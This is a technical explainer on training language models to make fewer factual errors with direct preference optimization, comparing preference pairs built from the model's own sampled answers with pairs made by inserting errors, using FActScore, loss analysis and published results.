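# Training language models to make fewer factual errors: preference pairs from sampled answers and from inserted errors

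## What the two kinds of preference pair are

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers call such falsehoods hallucinations. In work on summaries, the word also covers any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one, and in work on models that describe images, it covers objects that are not in the picture. For biographies and other long answers written from memory, it usually means a statement that is factually incorrect or that conflicts with an authoritative text such as Wikipedia, as in Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*.

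Models make factual errors partly because they first learn by predicting the next token in a huge body of text. Tian and colleagues give the example of a model that always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. It is nearly always right, yet it scores very badly whenever the training text uses any other wording. A model that gives some probability to many wordings and many cities, including wrong ones, scores better. Developers then usually train the model to imitate good answers. This shows the model what to write, but *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not directly discourage fluent errors.

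In preference training, the trainer takes two answers to one prompt, marks one as better, and adjusts the model towards it. The two answers form a preference pair, with the better one called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Human judges do not reliably mark the more accurate answer as better. Chaduvula and colleagues imagine a judge who, when the question is the capital of Australia, prefers a confident sentence about Sydney to the bare word "Canberra". Researchers who want fewer errors therefore build pairs in which "better" means "more accurate". The question is which of two sources of such pairs works better: two of the model's own attempts, or one good answer and a copy with mistakes inserted on purpose.

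### Counting false claims

A long answer is rarely true or false as a whole. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that sentences in ChatGPT biographies held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore used a smaller unit, a short statement that conveys one piece of information. This report calls these statements claims rather than "atomic facts", the paper's term, because many of them are not facts. One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia's television appearances contains eight claims, including one that she appeared in *ASAP*, one that *ASAP* is a TV show, and one about what the letters stand for. Human checkers found support in Wikipedia for four of the claims and no support for two. They set the other two aside as irrelevant because those only elaborated on the unsupported claims.

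Human checking cost Min and colleagues about 4 dollars per biography, so they built an automatic version. A program cuts the biography into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into claims. For each claim, a search component fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model reads them and judges the claim true or false. (Some variants add a statistical test of the claim's wording against the source.) If $A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$ and $C$ is the source, the answer's score is

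$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

This share is the answer's factual precision. An answer with $S$ correct claims out of $T$ has precision $S/T$ and error rate $1 - S/T$. Min and colleagues use "error rate" to mean the gap between the automatic score and the human one, which was under 2 percentage points for their best variants. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers, which excludes refusals. In human evaluation, the 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and its precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. Claims late in a biography were also wrong more often than early ones.

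FActScore's assumptions suit biographies better than most other writing. They are that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally, so a wrong birth year counts as much as a wrong profession. FActScore also checks claims against only one source, so a claim marked as unsupported may have support elsewhere. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 ChatGPT claims about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for 3. For other kinds of open-ended writing, researchers use related measures such as VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results. All these measures can give credit for claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to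 15 percentage points across the methods that gave long answers.

### The training rule

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the preference pairs to update the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to an existing method. In the older method, developers fitted a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well with it, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. DPO pursues the same goal without the separate model.

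Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one ("winner" and "loser"). Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training writes the whole answer $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO began. For any answer $y$, the quantity

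$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

measures how much likelier that answer has become since training began. The loss on one pair, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

The square brackets contain the change for the chosen response minus the change for the rejected one. The strength parameter $\beta$ scales this difference, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. So the loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

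At the start the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the scaled difference is 1 and the loss is about 0.31, so further changes can still reduce it substantially. With $\beta = 0.5$ the scaled difference is 5 and the loss is already below 0.01. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model.

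The formula takes two texts and a label showing which is preferred. It has no term for truth, so the model can learn about accuracy only from how the two texts differ.

In the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, both texts are samples from the reference model. When the pairs come from elsewhere and the model that produced them is unavailable, they advise first training the reference model on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between the model and its data. This issue is usually called on-policy versus off-policy data ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model), and authors draw the line in different places. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on image-describing models, calls a response on-policy if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$ for a small positive constant $\epsilon$, and credits the definition to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models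 via DPO* (2025). This definition is hard to apply literally, because an ordinary answer of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. It is more workable to call text on-policy if the model would plausibly write it, and off-policy if the model would almost never write it.

Other authors define "on-policy" more strictly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the term only for pairs generated by the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Amatya and colleagues go further and call pairs off-policy if they stay fixed while the model changes, even if the model wrote them. Under the looser definition, two samples from the starting model are on-policy, while a copy of a sample with some details altered may or may not be.

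### Both pairs for one prompt

The cellist Ilona Tarrant does not exist; her biographies and the facts of her life are inventions for the sake of the example. The prompt asks for a short biography, and the model in training produces two answers. Sample A reads:

> Ilona Tarrant is a British cellist, born in Leeds in 1951. She studied in Manchester, made her first recording, of the Elgar concerto, in 1974, and founded the Wharfe Quartet. She taught in Glasgow until she retired in 2012.

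Sample B reads:

> Ilona Tarrant was born in York to a family of musicians and took up the cello at six. She studied in Manchester and Paris, won a national competition in 1970, recorded the Bach suites and taught in Glasgow.

Each splits into ten claims, which a checker compares with the invented record of her life.

| Claim in sample A | Correct? | Claim in sample B | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
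| British | yes | born in York | no |
| a cellist | yes | from a family of musicians | yes |
| born in Leeds | yes | a cellist | yes |
| born in 1951 | yes | began at six | no |
| studied in Manchester | yes | studied in Manchester | yes |
| first recorded the Elgar concerto | yes | studied in Paris | no |
| made that recording in 1974 | no | won a national competition | yes |
| founded the Wharfe Quartet | no | won it in 1970 | no |
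| taught in Glasgow | yes | recorded the Bach suites | no |
| retired in 2012 | yes | taught in Glasgow | yes |

Sample A has a precision of 0.8 and sample B has 0.5, so A becomes the chosen response and B the rejected one in a sampled pair. In practice, researchers draw more than two answers. *FLAME* (2024), a study of factuality training, sampled ten biographies of each person, compared all 45 possible pairings by FActScore and discarded the ties. Tian and colleagues build pairs the same way. They rank answers either by checking them against Wikipedia or by self-estimated confidence, which is how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked about a claim repeatedly.

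A and B share only three claims out of ten, and they also differ in wording, order and choice of subject. Accuracy is one difference among many, and the label "better" applies to the whole text. The chosen response contains two false claims, about the recording date and the founding of the quartet. The rejected response contains two true claims that the chosen one lacks, about her family and the competition. When answers are long, both responses in a sampled pair mix true and false claims, and the label doesn't show which phrases made one response better.

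For an inserted-error pair, the trainer keeps sample A as the chosen response and has an editor, usually another language model, falsify two details in a copy:

> Ilona Tarrant is a British cellist, born in Bristol in 1951. She studied in Manchester, made her first recording, of the Dvořák concerto, in 1974, and founded the Wharfe Quartet. She taught in Glasgow until she retired in 2012.

The copy is the rejected response. Its precision is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the original, but 37 of its 39 words are the same and in the same order. Only the birthplace and the concerto differ, and the trainer knows that both changes are for the worse because the editor was instructed to make them.

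The model's own two mistakes, the date and the quartet, appear in both responses, so the pair gives no information about them. Trainers can keep such mistakes out of the chosen response by starting from an answer that a checker has passed. Chaduvula and colleagues did this for part of a set of 45,000 pairs, prompting a language model to add plausible but incorrect claims to factually correct responses. Even then, the editor chooses the falsehoods, and what the loss can teach depends heavily on whether the trained model was ever likely to write them (for example, that Tarrant came from Bristol). In a corrected pair, by contrast, the rejected response is the model's own answer, and the chosen response is that answer with its errors corrected.

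### The question, and what can answer it

One way to compare the two kinds of pair is to train two copies of the same model, one on sampled pairs and the other on inserted-error pairs, with the same prompts and budget. Counting the true and false claims in their answers to new prompts then shows which kind leaves fewer false claims per answer without losing true ones.

The last condition matters because precision ignores what an answer leaves out. Cutting sample A to its first sentence raises its precision from 0.8 to 1 but removes four true claims. DPO can unintentionally train a model to shorten its answers in this way, since more accurate answers tend to be shorter, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes. To guard against this, researchers report the counts of correct and incorrect claims separately or add a measure of recall. Amatya and colleagues define recall at $K$ as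 $\min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of correct claims in an answer and $K$ is the fixed number it ought to reach. They define F1@$K$ as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With $K = 8$, the full sample A scores 0.89 and the cut version 0.67, so the full version ranks higher, as most readers would want.

"Budget" is also ambiguous, because two training sets with the same number of pairs can take very different amounts of work to build. Min and colleagues counted roughly 35 claims per ChatGPT biography. At that length, ten biographies of the same person need 350 checks and give at most 45 sampled pairs, or about eight checks per pair. An inserted-error pair needs one edit, plus whatever work it took to establish that the original was sound. An experiment that uses equal numbers of each kind of pair therefore doesn't control for the work needed to make them.

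The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change only the source of the pairs and keep the model, prompts and training settings fixed. Trials of a single source show whether it beats no training, but comparing gains across papers is risky. Amatya and colleagues reran five methods of factuality training, one of which uses DPO, and found that no base model or evaluation set was common to all five original papers. On a shared benchmark, none of the five improved significantly on the untrained model, except in two cases with long answers. Analysis of the loss can predict which pairs a model should learn more from, but these predictions still need to be tested. Some of the tests come from work on image-describing models, where researchers use the same loss and face the same choice of pairs.

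## What the DPO loss does with a sampled error and with an inserted one

Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step moves the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one pair, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_l) - \Delta(y_w)]\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

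The last pair of brackets sets the direction of the step, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and the factor in front sets its size. This factor equals $\beta/2$ for every pair at the start, when both changes are zero, and shrinks as the model separates the two responses.

This factor depends on how far the two probabilities have moved since training began, not on their initial values. A rejected response that the model almost never writes therefore gets the same initial weight as one it writes often.

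### One word in a biography

At each position, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a biography of Ilona Tarrant has reached the words "her instrument was the". The model gives the correct answer, "cello", a probability of 0.55, "violin" 0.30, "accordion" 0.0001, and all other wrong answers 0.1499 between them, so it names the wrong instrument 45% of the time.

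This simplified example treats each instrument as one token and assumes that both responses have the same text before it. It also lets each logit move independently, whereas a real model computes all its logits from shared parameters. Under these assumptions, a DPO step raises the chosen word's logit, lowers the rejected word's logit by the same amount and leaves the others alone. The table shows the result of raising the first and lowering the second by 1, which multiplies the chosen word's weight by about 2.72 and divides the rejected word's weight by the same factor, before the softmax divides every weight by the new total.

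| Chosen word | Rejected word | "cello" | "violin" | Error at this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 0.55 | 0.30 | 45% |
| cello | violin | 0.85 | 0.06 | 15% |
| cello | accordion | 0.77 | 0.15 | 23% |
| cello | none | 0.77 | 0.15 | 23% |
| violin | accordion | 0.36 | 0.54 | 64% |

Rejecting "violin", which the model often writes, removes two thirds of the error. Rejecting "accordion" removes about half, but so does raising the probability of "cello" without rejecting any word. Rejecting "accordion" itself accounts for only about 0.003 percentage points of the improvement, because the model already gave that word almost no probability.

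The last row shows the harm when the chosen response contains an error. This could happen if an editor starts from an unchecked answer and replaces one false instrument with another.

The loss doesn't distinguish between these cases. In all three rows with two words, the gap between the chosen and rejected logits grows by 2, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the model is becoming more accurate.

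The step depends on how much probability the reference model gives to the false word, not on who wrote it. If the editor inserts "violin", the step is exactly the same as for a sampled "violin". Trainers can measure this probability before they use the pair.

Sampling can miss errors, because it finds one only when the two answers differ. If two samples both reach this slot, one has "cello" and the other "violin" about 33% of the time. If the model instead gave "violin" a probability of 0.98 and "cello" 0.01, only 2% of pairs would differ this way, and nearly all the others would have "violin" in both answers. An editor who knows the right answer can build a useful pair every time.

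The assumption of independent logits is the most serious weakness of the example, because it rules out any effect of one lesson on another. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, approximate this effect for a single training step as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u).$$

Here $x_u$ is the example the model trains on, $x_o$ is another example, and $\eta$ is the step size. $G$ is the change that the loss pushes toward on the training example. $K$ measures how similarly the model's outputs on the two examples depend on its parameters, and $A$ depends on the model's current predictions for $x_o$. In the paper's demonstration with handwritten digits, training on a 4 also affects the predictions for images of a 9, because the two look alike.

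Rejecting "accordion" could thus also lower the probability of "violin", if the model represents both as unsupported claims about Tarrant. It could also lower the probability of "cello", which is at least as similar to "violin" as "accordion" is. The formula doesn't determine which happens. Ren and Sutherland also hypothesize that this kind of spillover causes some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts it learned as the answer to another.

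### Which words get the credit

Deciding which parts of a labelled response to reward or penalise is known as credit assignment. DPO does this mechanically. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. If $k$ is the position where the two responses first differ, and $c$ is the prompt plus the text they share before it, the brackets in the gradient become

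$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,k} \mid c) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,k} \mid c) + \text{(terms for later tokens)}.$$

Every token before position $k$ contributes the same term to both responses, so these terms cancel in the subtraction. In the inserted-error pair from the previous section, the terms for "Ilona Tarrant is a British cellist, born in" cancel, and the first terms that remain are those for "Leeds" and "Bristol".

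The gradients for the later words don't cancel exactly, because those words follow different text in the two answers. The term for "1951" compares its probability after Leeds with its probability after Bristol. For most such words the two gradients should be close, so their difference should be small. The step therefore mostly affects the altered words and does little to correct the model's own mistakes about the recording date and the quartet.

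The DPO loss treats the sampled pair very differently. Samples A and B share only their first two words, "Ilona Tarrant". They first differ between "is" and "was", which has nothing to do with accuracy, and this is the only contrast in which both words follow the same text. After that, training pushes up the probability of everything in A and pushes down the probability of everything in B.

Of the 20 claims in the two samples, the loss pushes 13 in the right direction (the eight true ones in A and the five false ones in B) and seven in the wrong direction. Three true claims appear in both samples, so the pushes on them roughly offset each other, which leaves ten right and four wrong.

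These mistakes partly average out over many pairs. Suppose two samples make ten claims each, and one says "cello" where the other says "violin". If each of the other nine claims in either sample is independently right with probability 0.6, and the trainer discards ties, the sample with "cello" becomes the chosen response in about 72% of such pairs.

With 35 claims per answer, roughly the number in a ChatGPT biography, the figure falls to about 61%. The label still favours true claims on average, but the signal about any one claim gets weaker as answers get longer. An inserted-error pair made by falsifying a true claim is always labelled correctly.

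Work on mathematics suggests that this problem matters in practice. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained models on new maths problems that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote to resemble those in two standard benchmarks. A wrong solution often contains correct steps, and a solution with the right final answer may contain wrong steps.

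With pairs of whole correct and whole incorrect solutions, performance largely stopped improving as the researchers added problems. They then used the model's own continuations to find the step after which it could no longer be expected to recover, and ended the rejected response there. With these pairs, accuracy kept improving, matching the gain from eight times as much training on correct solutions alone.

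This is evidence for applying the loss to a specific mistake, but it isn't evidence for inserting errors, because the mistakes were the model's own. Biographies also differ from proofs in that a wrong birthplace doesn't usually make the rest of the answer wrong, so there may be no single critical step to find. A more direct remedy for sampled answers is to exclude the sentences whose label is wrong from the loss, as Mask-DPO does.

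### Whether a model can learn text it would never write

So far the argument has mostly concerned the rejected response. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* makes a different argument, about the chosen one. Like the older reinforcement-learning method, DPO trades a reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

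$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the trained model gives some response a positive probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, the fraction and the penalty both grow without limit. The paper concludes that a model can never learn a chosen response that is strictly off-policy.

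This argument applies to pairs whose chosen response comes from a person or a stronger model, so it gives no reason to avoid the Tarrant pair with inserted errors, whose chosen response is the model's own sample. The paper counts a reference answer as on-policy if the model has already trained on it. The paper's objection to inserted errors is the one from the slot example, that the model's own errors don't appear in the pairs, so training does little to reduce them.

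Even for the chosen response, "never" is too strong. The penalty is infinite only when the reference probability is zero, and a softmax always gives positive probabilities. Raising one word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 gives a KL divergence of about 3.9, compared with 0.09 for raising it from 0.30 to 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for the larger increase is still only 0.39.

The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO:

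$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a word whose reward is 1 higher than that of its rivals sees its odds multiplied by about 22,000, enough to lift it from 0.0001 to 0.69. With $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is about 7, and the word stays below 0.001. Whether a model can learn an unlikely fact therefore depends on $\beta$ and the size of the reward, as well as on the starting probability.

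Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, give a more defensible version. They describe DPO as reweighting the reference model's responses and assume that the weights are bounded. If so, a response that is unlikely enough under the reference model remains unlikely even with the largest weight.

The 2025 paper on image-describing models also makes an argument about the steps of training, which is more convincing than its argument about infinity. The weight DPO gives a pair shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely than it was at the start of training, even if that response is still very unlikely.

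Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.05. If its log-probability rises by 40 and the rejected response's doesn't change, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the sigmoid factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, and training on that pair nearly stops. But each token's probability has risen only from 0.05 to about 0.06, so the model still wouldn't write the response. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model on such responses before DPO starts.

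Yu and colleagues also claim that a model's dominant error stays dominant under off-policy training. Their proof doesn't establish this for DPO, because it covers only ordinary training on one correct token, with no rejected response. It also compares the dominant error only with words other than the training target, so it leaves open whether "cello" can overtake "violin" when "cello" is the target.

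The proof also has a sign error in its last step. It concludes that the gap between the dominant error and the other words never shrinks, but its update formula implies that the gap never grows. In the slot example, raising "cello" alone cuts the lead of "violin" over "accordion" from 0.30 to 0.15. The proof still supports the weaker claim that training on one word doesn't by itself make the model rank another correct word above the dominant error.

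### Pushing down improbable text

The calculation with "accordion" suggests that rejecting an improbable word is wasted effort. Ren and Sutherland argue that it can do harm. They call the mechanism the squeezing effect, and it comes from how softmax probabilities change when training lowers one of them.

Suppose training rejects "accordion" and has no chosen word following the same text. The gradient then lowers the logit of "accordion" and raises every other logit in proportion to that word's current probability. After a step of size 1, "cello" rises from 0.55 to 0.63, "violin" falls from 0.30 to 0.27, and the other wrong answers together fall from 0.15 to 0.10 (assuming many words share that probability). "Accordion" started at only 0.0001, so nearly all of the gain for "cello" came from "violin" and the other wrong answers.

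This reduces the error only because the model's most probable word was correct. If the model had started with "violin" at 0.55 and "cello" at 0.30, the same step would have raised "violin" to 0.63 and cut "cello" to 0.27. Squeezing raises the probability of whichever word is already most probable. For obscure people, that word is likely to be wrong, because models are wrong about them more often than right.

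Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple classifier, the rejected option loses probability and the most likely remaining option gains it. They say this squeezing effect generally gets worse when the rejected option is already unlikely, but they don't guarantee it.

This would explain why, in DPO with off-policy pairs, the probability of the chosen response often falls along with that of the rejected one. In their runs, none of the responses they tracked became more likely during DPO, and they suggest that the lost probability went to the model's most likely outputs. Other researchers call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two as the same phenomenon and also traces it to the push against rejected responses.

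Ren and Sutherland warn that the effect is more complicated when training pushes one response up and another down. This matters for inserted errors, where both responses have the same text before the first altered word. At that word, the push towards the chosen word lowers every logit in proportion to its probability, and the push against the rejected word raises every logit by the same amount. These changes cancel, which is why only two logits moved in the slot example.

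The model wrote most of the other words in the altered copy itself, so they aren't improbable. Squeezing is therefore a bigger risk when another writer produced the whole rejected response than when an editor changed a few details.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, study the same problem in models that describe images. They call rejected responses with near-zero probability "easy negatives" and argue that DPO's own weighting only partly reduces their influence. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so the weighting doesn't reduce their influence at all. The paper's method multiplies the rejected response's term by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the average log-probability of the response's tokens falls.

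With this change, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 142.6 on a common measure of image captions, against 136.9 for ordinary DPO. The measure is based on similarity to human captions, so it is only indirect evidence about false claims.

The method would also miss most inserted errors. Replacing "violin" with "accordion" lowers the log-probability of that word by 8, but in a response of 39 tokens it lowers the average per token by only 0.2. A trainer who wants to find implausible insertions has to check the log-probability of the altered words.

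### When sampling from the model helps

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when it helps to train on the model's own samples and when it helps to lower the probability of rejected responses. They ran these tests first on small artificial problems with known best answers, then on language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

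In one set of tests, the reward depended only on answer length. Fresh samples from the current model sped up learning and improved results when the best length was one the model rarely produced, but made little difference when it was close to the average in the data, about 203 tokens.

The benefit of lowering the probability of rejected responses followed a similar pattern. DPO clearly beat training on the chosen responses alone when the best answers were rare, and the two did about equally well when the best answers were common. Combining DPO with fresh samples worked better than either alone when the best answers were rare.

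Fully accurate biographies are rare in this sense. If a model is right about 80% of its claims and its errors are independent, an answer with 35 claims is entirely correct about once in 2,500 attempts. Real errors cluster, so fully correct answers may be more common than that, but these results suggest that both techniques should help with factuality training.

The experiments don't directly compare sampled and inserted errors, however. Tajwar and colleagues use "on-policy sampling" to mean drawing new answers as the model changes, so they don't count DPO on a fixed set of pairs, even when the starting model wrote both responses. Most sampled pairs in factuality research come from fixed sets, so the benefit of fresh samples only partly applies to them.

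One of their results is evidence against using very similar pairs. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own samples made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely. The chosen responses became more likely when a 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the contrast to the greater difference between the responses in each pair and to the capacity of the model. Their two runs differ in both model and data, so comparing them can't separate these causes. But the responses in an inserted-error pair are about as similar as they can be, with 37 of 39 words matching. The loss allows the log-probabilities of both responses to fall, because it depends only on the gap between their changes. A rise of 5 for the preferred response and a fall of 5 for the other give the same loss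 as falls of 5 and 15.

### What the experiments should find

The analysis doesn't say which source of pairs is better overall, since sampled pairs target the right errors with noisy labels and inserted-error pairs have precise labels but may target the wrong errors. It does make several predictions:

- With the chosen response held fixed, rejecting an error that the model often makes should lower the error rate more than rejecting one it almost never makes. If there is no difference, lessons about one false claim must be spreading to others through the shared parameters.
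- If inserted errors are implausible, training on the chosen responses alone should give most of the same benefit. Any experiment with inserted errors needs this comparison.
- Inserted errors should do harm when the editor starts from false claims and replaces them with less likely ones. Checking the original answer first should prevent this.
- Sampled pairs should become less efficient as answers get longer, unless the trainer removes or masks the claims whose label is wrong. They should also do little about errors that the model repeats in nearly every sample.
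- Pairs that combine the model's own error with a local correction should do well, provided that the correction isn't too improbable for the model to learn.

All of these assume that the model learns about the facts in the pair. It could instead learn a stylistic difference between chosen and rejected responses, such as length or the editor's usual wording.

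## Training on sampled answers ranked by an outside fact-check

DPO on sampled pairs can lower the error rate even though it trains the model in the wrong direction on many individual claims, favoring false ones in the preferred answer and disfavoring true ones in the rejected answer. Tian and colleagues first showed this for long answers in a November 2023 preprint, with a revised conference version in 2024. Later researchers mostly kept their method and changed one part of it.

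### The original recipe

The conference version uses 463 well-known people, with 288 for training, 50 for validation and 125 for testing. (The preprint had 296 for training and 59 for testing.) Llama-1 7B (Meta, February 2023) generated ten one-paragraph biographies for each person in the training set. The team set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 1, so the ten biographies differed.

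The team then used FActScore to rank the two biographies in each of the 45 possible pairs per person and dropped ties, so the 2,880 biographies give at most 12,960 pairs. The medical set has 150 training conditions, with six questions per condition and six answers per question, which gives at most 13,500 pairs.

Before DPO, the model learned to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad. The model after this stage is the best baseline, because it has seen the same texts but not the ranking. The conference version's results give these error rates:

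| Model | Task | Imitation only | After DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | biographies | 30.4% | 18.8% | 38% |
| Llama-1 7B | medical questions | 40.0% | 25.4% | 37% |
| Llama-2 7B | biographies | 31.3% | 12.0% | 62% |
| Llama-2 7B | medical questions | 37.3% | 19.1% | 49% |

In the medical rows, a claim counted in the model's favour only if it was both correct and relevant. The number of correct claims per answer rose in all four cases, so the models didn't become more accurate just by writing less.

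The paper's best-known figures come from a different comparison, with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's dialogue version of Llama-2. The preprint reports that the trained model's error rate was 58% lower than the chat model's for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions. The conference abstract changes these figures to 53% and 50%. The medical figure is correct, but the paper's results table gives biography error rates of 22.6% for the chat model and 12.0% for the trained model, a reduction of 47%. The trained model's rate is 53% of the chat model's, so the abstract may have reported the share of errors that remained.

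The baselines also changed between versions. The imitation-only Llama-1 model had an error rate of 43.2% on biographies in the preprint and 30.4% in the conference version, while the DPO model had 18.8% in both, so the relative reduction fell from 56% to 38%. The people in the test set and the wording of the prompt both changed, and either could explain the difference.

When the team started from Llama-2-Chat instead of the raw model, DPO lowered the error rate from 22.6% to 17.9% on biographies and from 38.1% to 33.3% on medical questions. These smaller gains probably show more accurately how much the method would help a finished assistant.

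It's also unclear whether Llama-2 was trained on pairs sampled from its own answers. The dataset description says that Llama-1 7B wrote the answers, and it mentions no separate set for Llama-2. If both models trained on the same pairs, the largest gains came from training on another model's answers, which Llama-2 had first been trained to imitate.

FActScore both ranked the training pairs and scored the results, so the model could have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. To test this, Tian and colleagues hired people through the website Prolific to count the total and incorrect facts in 25 answers per model, using the relevant Wikipedia article. By their count, Llama-1's error rate fell from 41.8% to 15.4% on biographies and from 33.8% to 16.2% on medical questions. FActScore's estimates for biographies were 33.1% and 7.9%, which were too low by about eight points both before and after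 training. The improvement was real, but 25 answers per model are too few to measure it precisely.

The trained model wrote less naturally than the imitation-only model. GPT-4 rated the trained model's writing more fluent in only 33 of 100 comparisons. The preprint also reports that some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

### Factuality pairs as part of general training

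Developers want an assistant to follow instructions as well as get facts right. *FLAME* used Llama-2 70B, a model from July 2023, to test whether factuality pairs still help when they are only part of the training.

The standard procedure in the experiment had two stages. The model first imitated 3,200 human-written answers, then went through DPO on about 18,500 pairs ranked by helpfulness, which the model itself scored from 1 to 5. FLAME adds factuality pairs to the second stage:

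1. The model judges whether a prompt needs facts. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, and a request for a story about a pig on the moon doesn't.
2. For each fact-seeking prompt, a checker scores the claims in the model's four sampled answers against Wikipedia.
3. The answer with the highest share of correct claims becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response.
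4. If the helpfulness scores of the two answers differ by more than 0.5, the trainer discards the pair.

The last step makes the model less likely to learn to be unhelpful as it learns to be accurate. It left 3,315 factuality pairs for the standard model.

FLAME also changes the imitation stage. For fact-seeking prompts, it replaces the human answers with answers from the pre-trained model, because human answers may contain facts the model doesn't know, and training on those may teach it to guess. The table shows the FActScore (higher is better) on 183 biographies, 241 fact-seeking prompts from the Alpaca Eval benchmark, and 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from the FAVA collection. The win rate is the share of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the standard model's.

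| Imitation stage | Pairs in DPO | Biographies | Alpaca facts | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human answers | none | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
| human answers | helpfulness (standard) | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| human answers | factuality | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8% |
| human answers | both | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7% |
| mixed answers | none | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 29.1% |
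| mixed answers | helpfulness | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| mixed answers | both (FLAME) | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |

In the paper's main result, FLAME beats the standard model by 5.6 points on biographies without losing helpfulness. Changing the imitation stage adds 4.0 of those points, and the factuality pairs then add 1.6. The pairs matter more on the other two sets, where they contribute 4.8 of 7.1 points and 3.9 of 6.0.

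Training on factuality pairs alone made the model more accurate than training on helpfulness pairs did, but GPT-4 preferred its answers to the standard model's only 40.8% of the time. Training on both kinds of pairs restored the model's helpfulness and kept part of the gain in accuracy.

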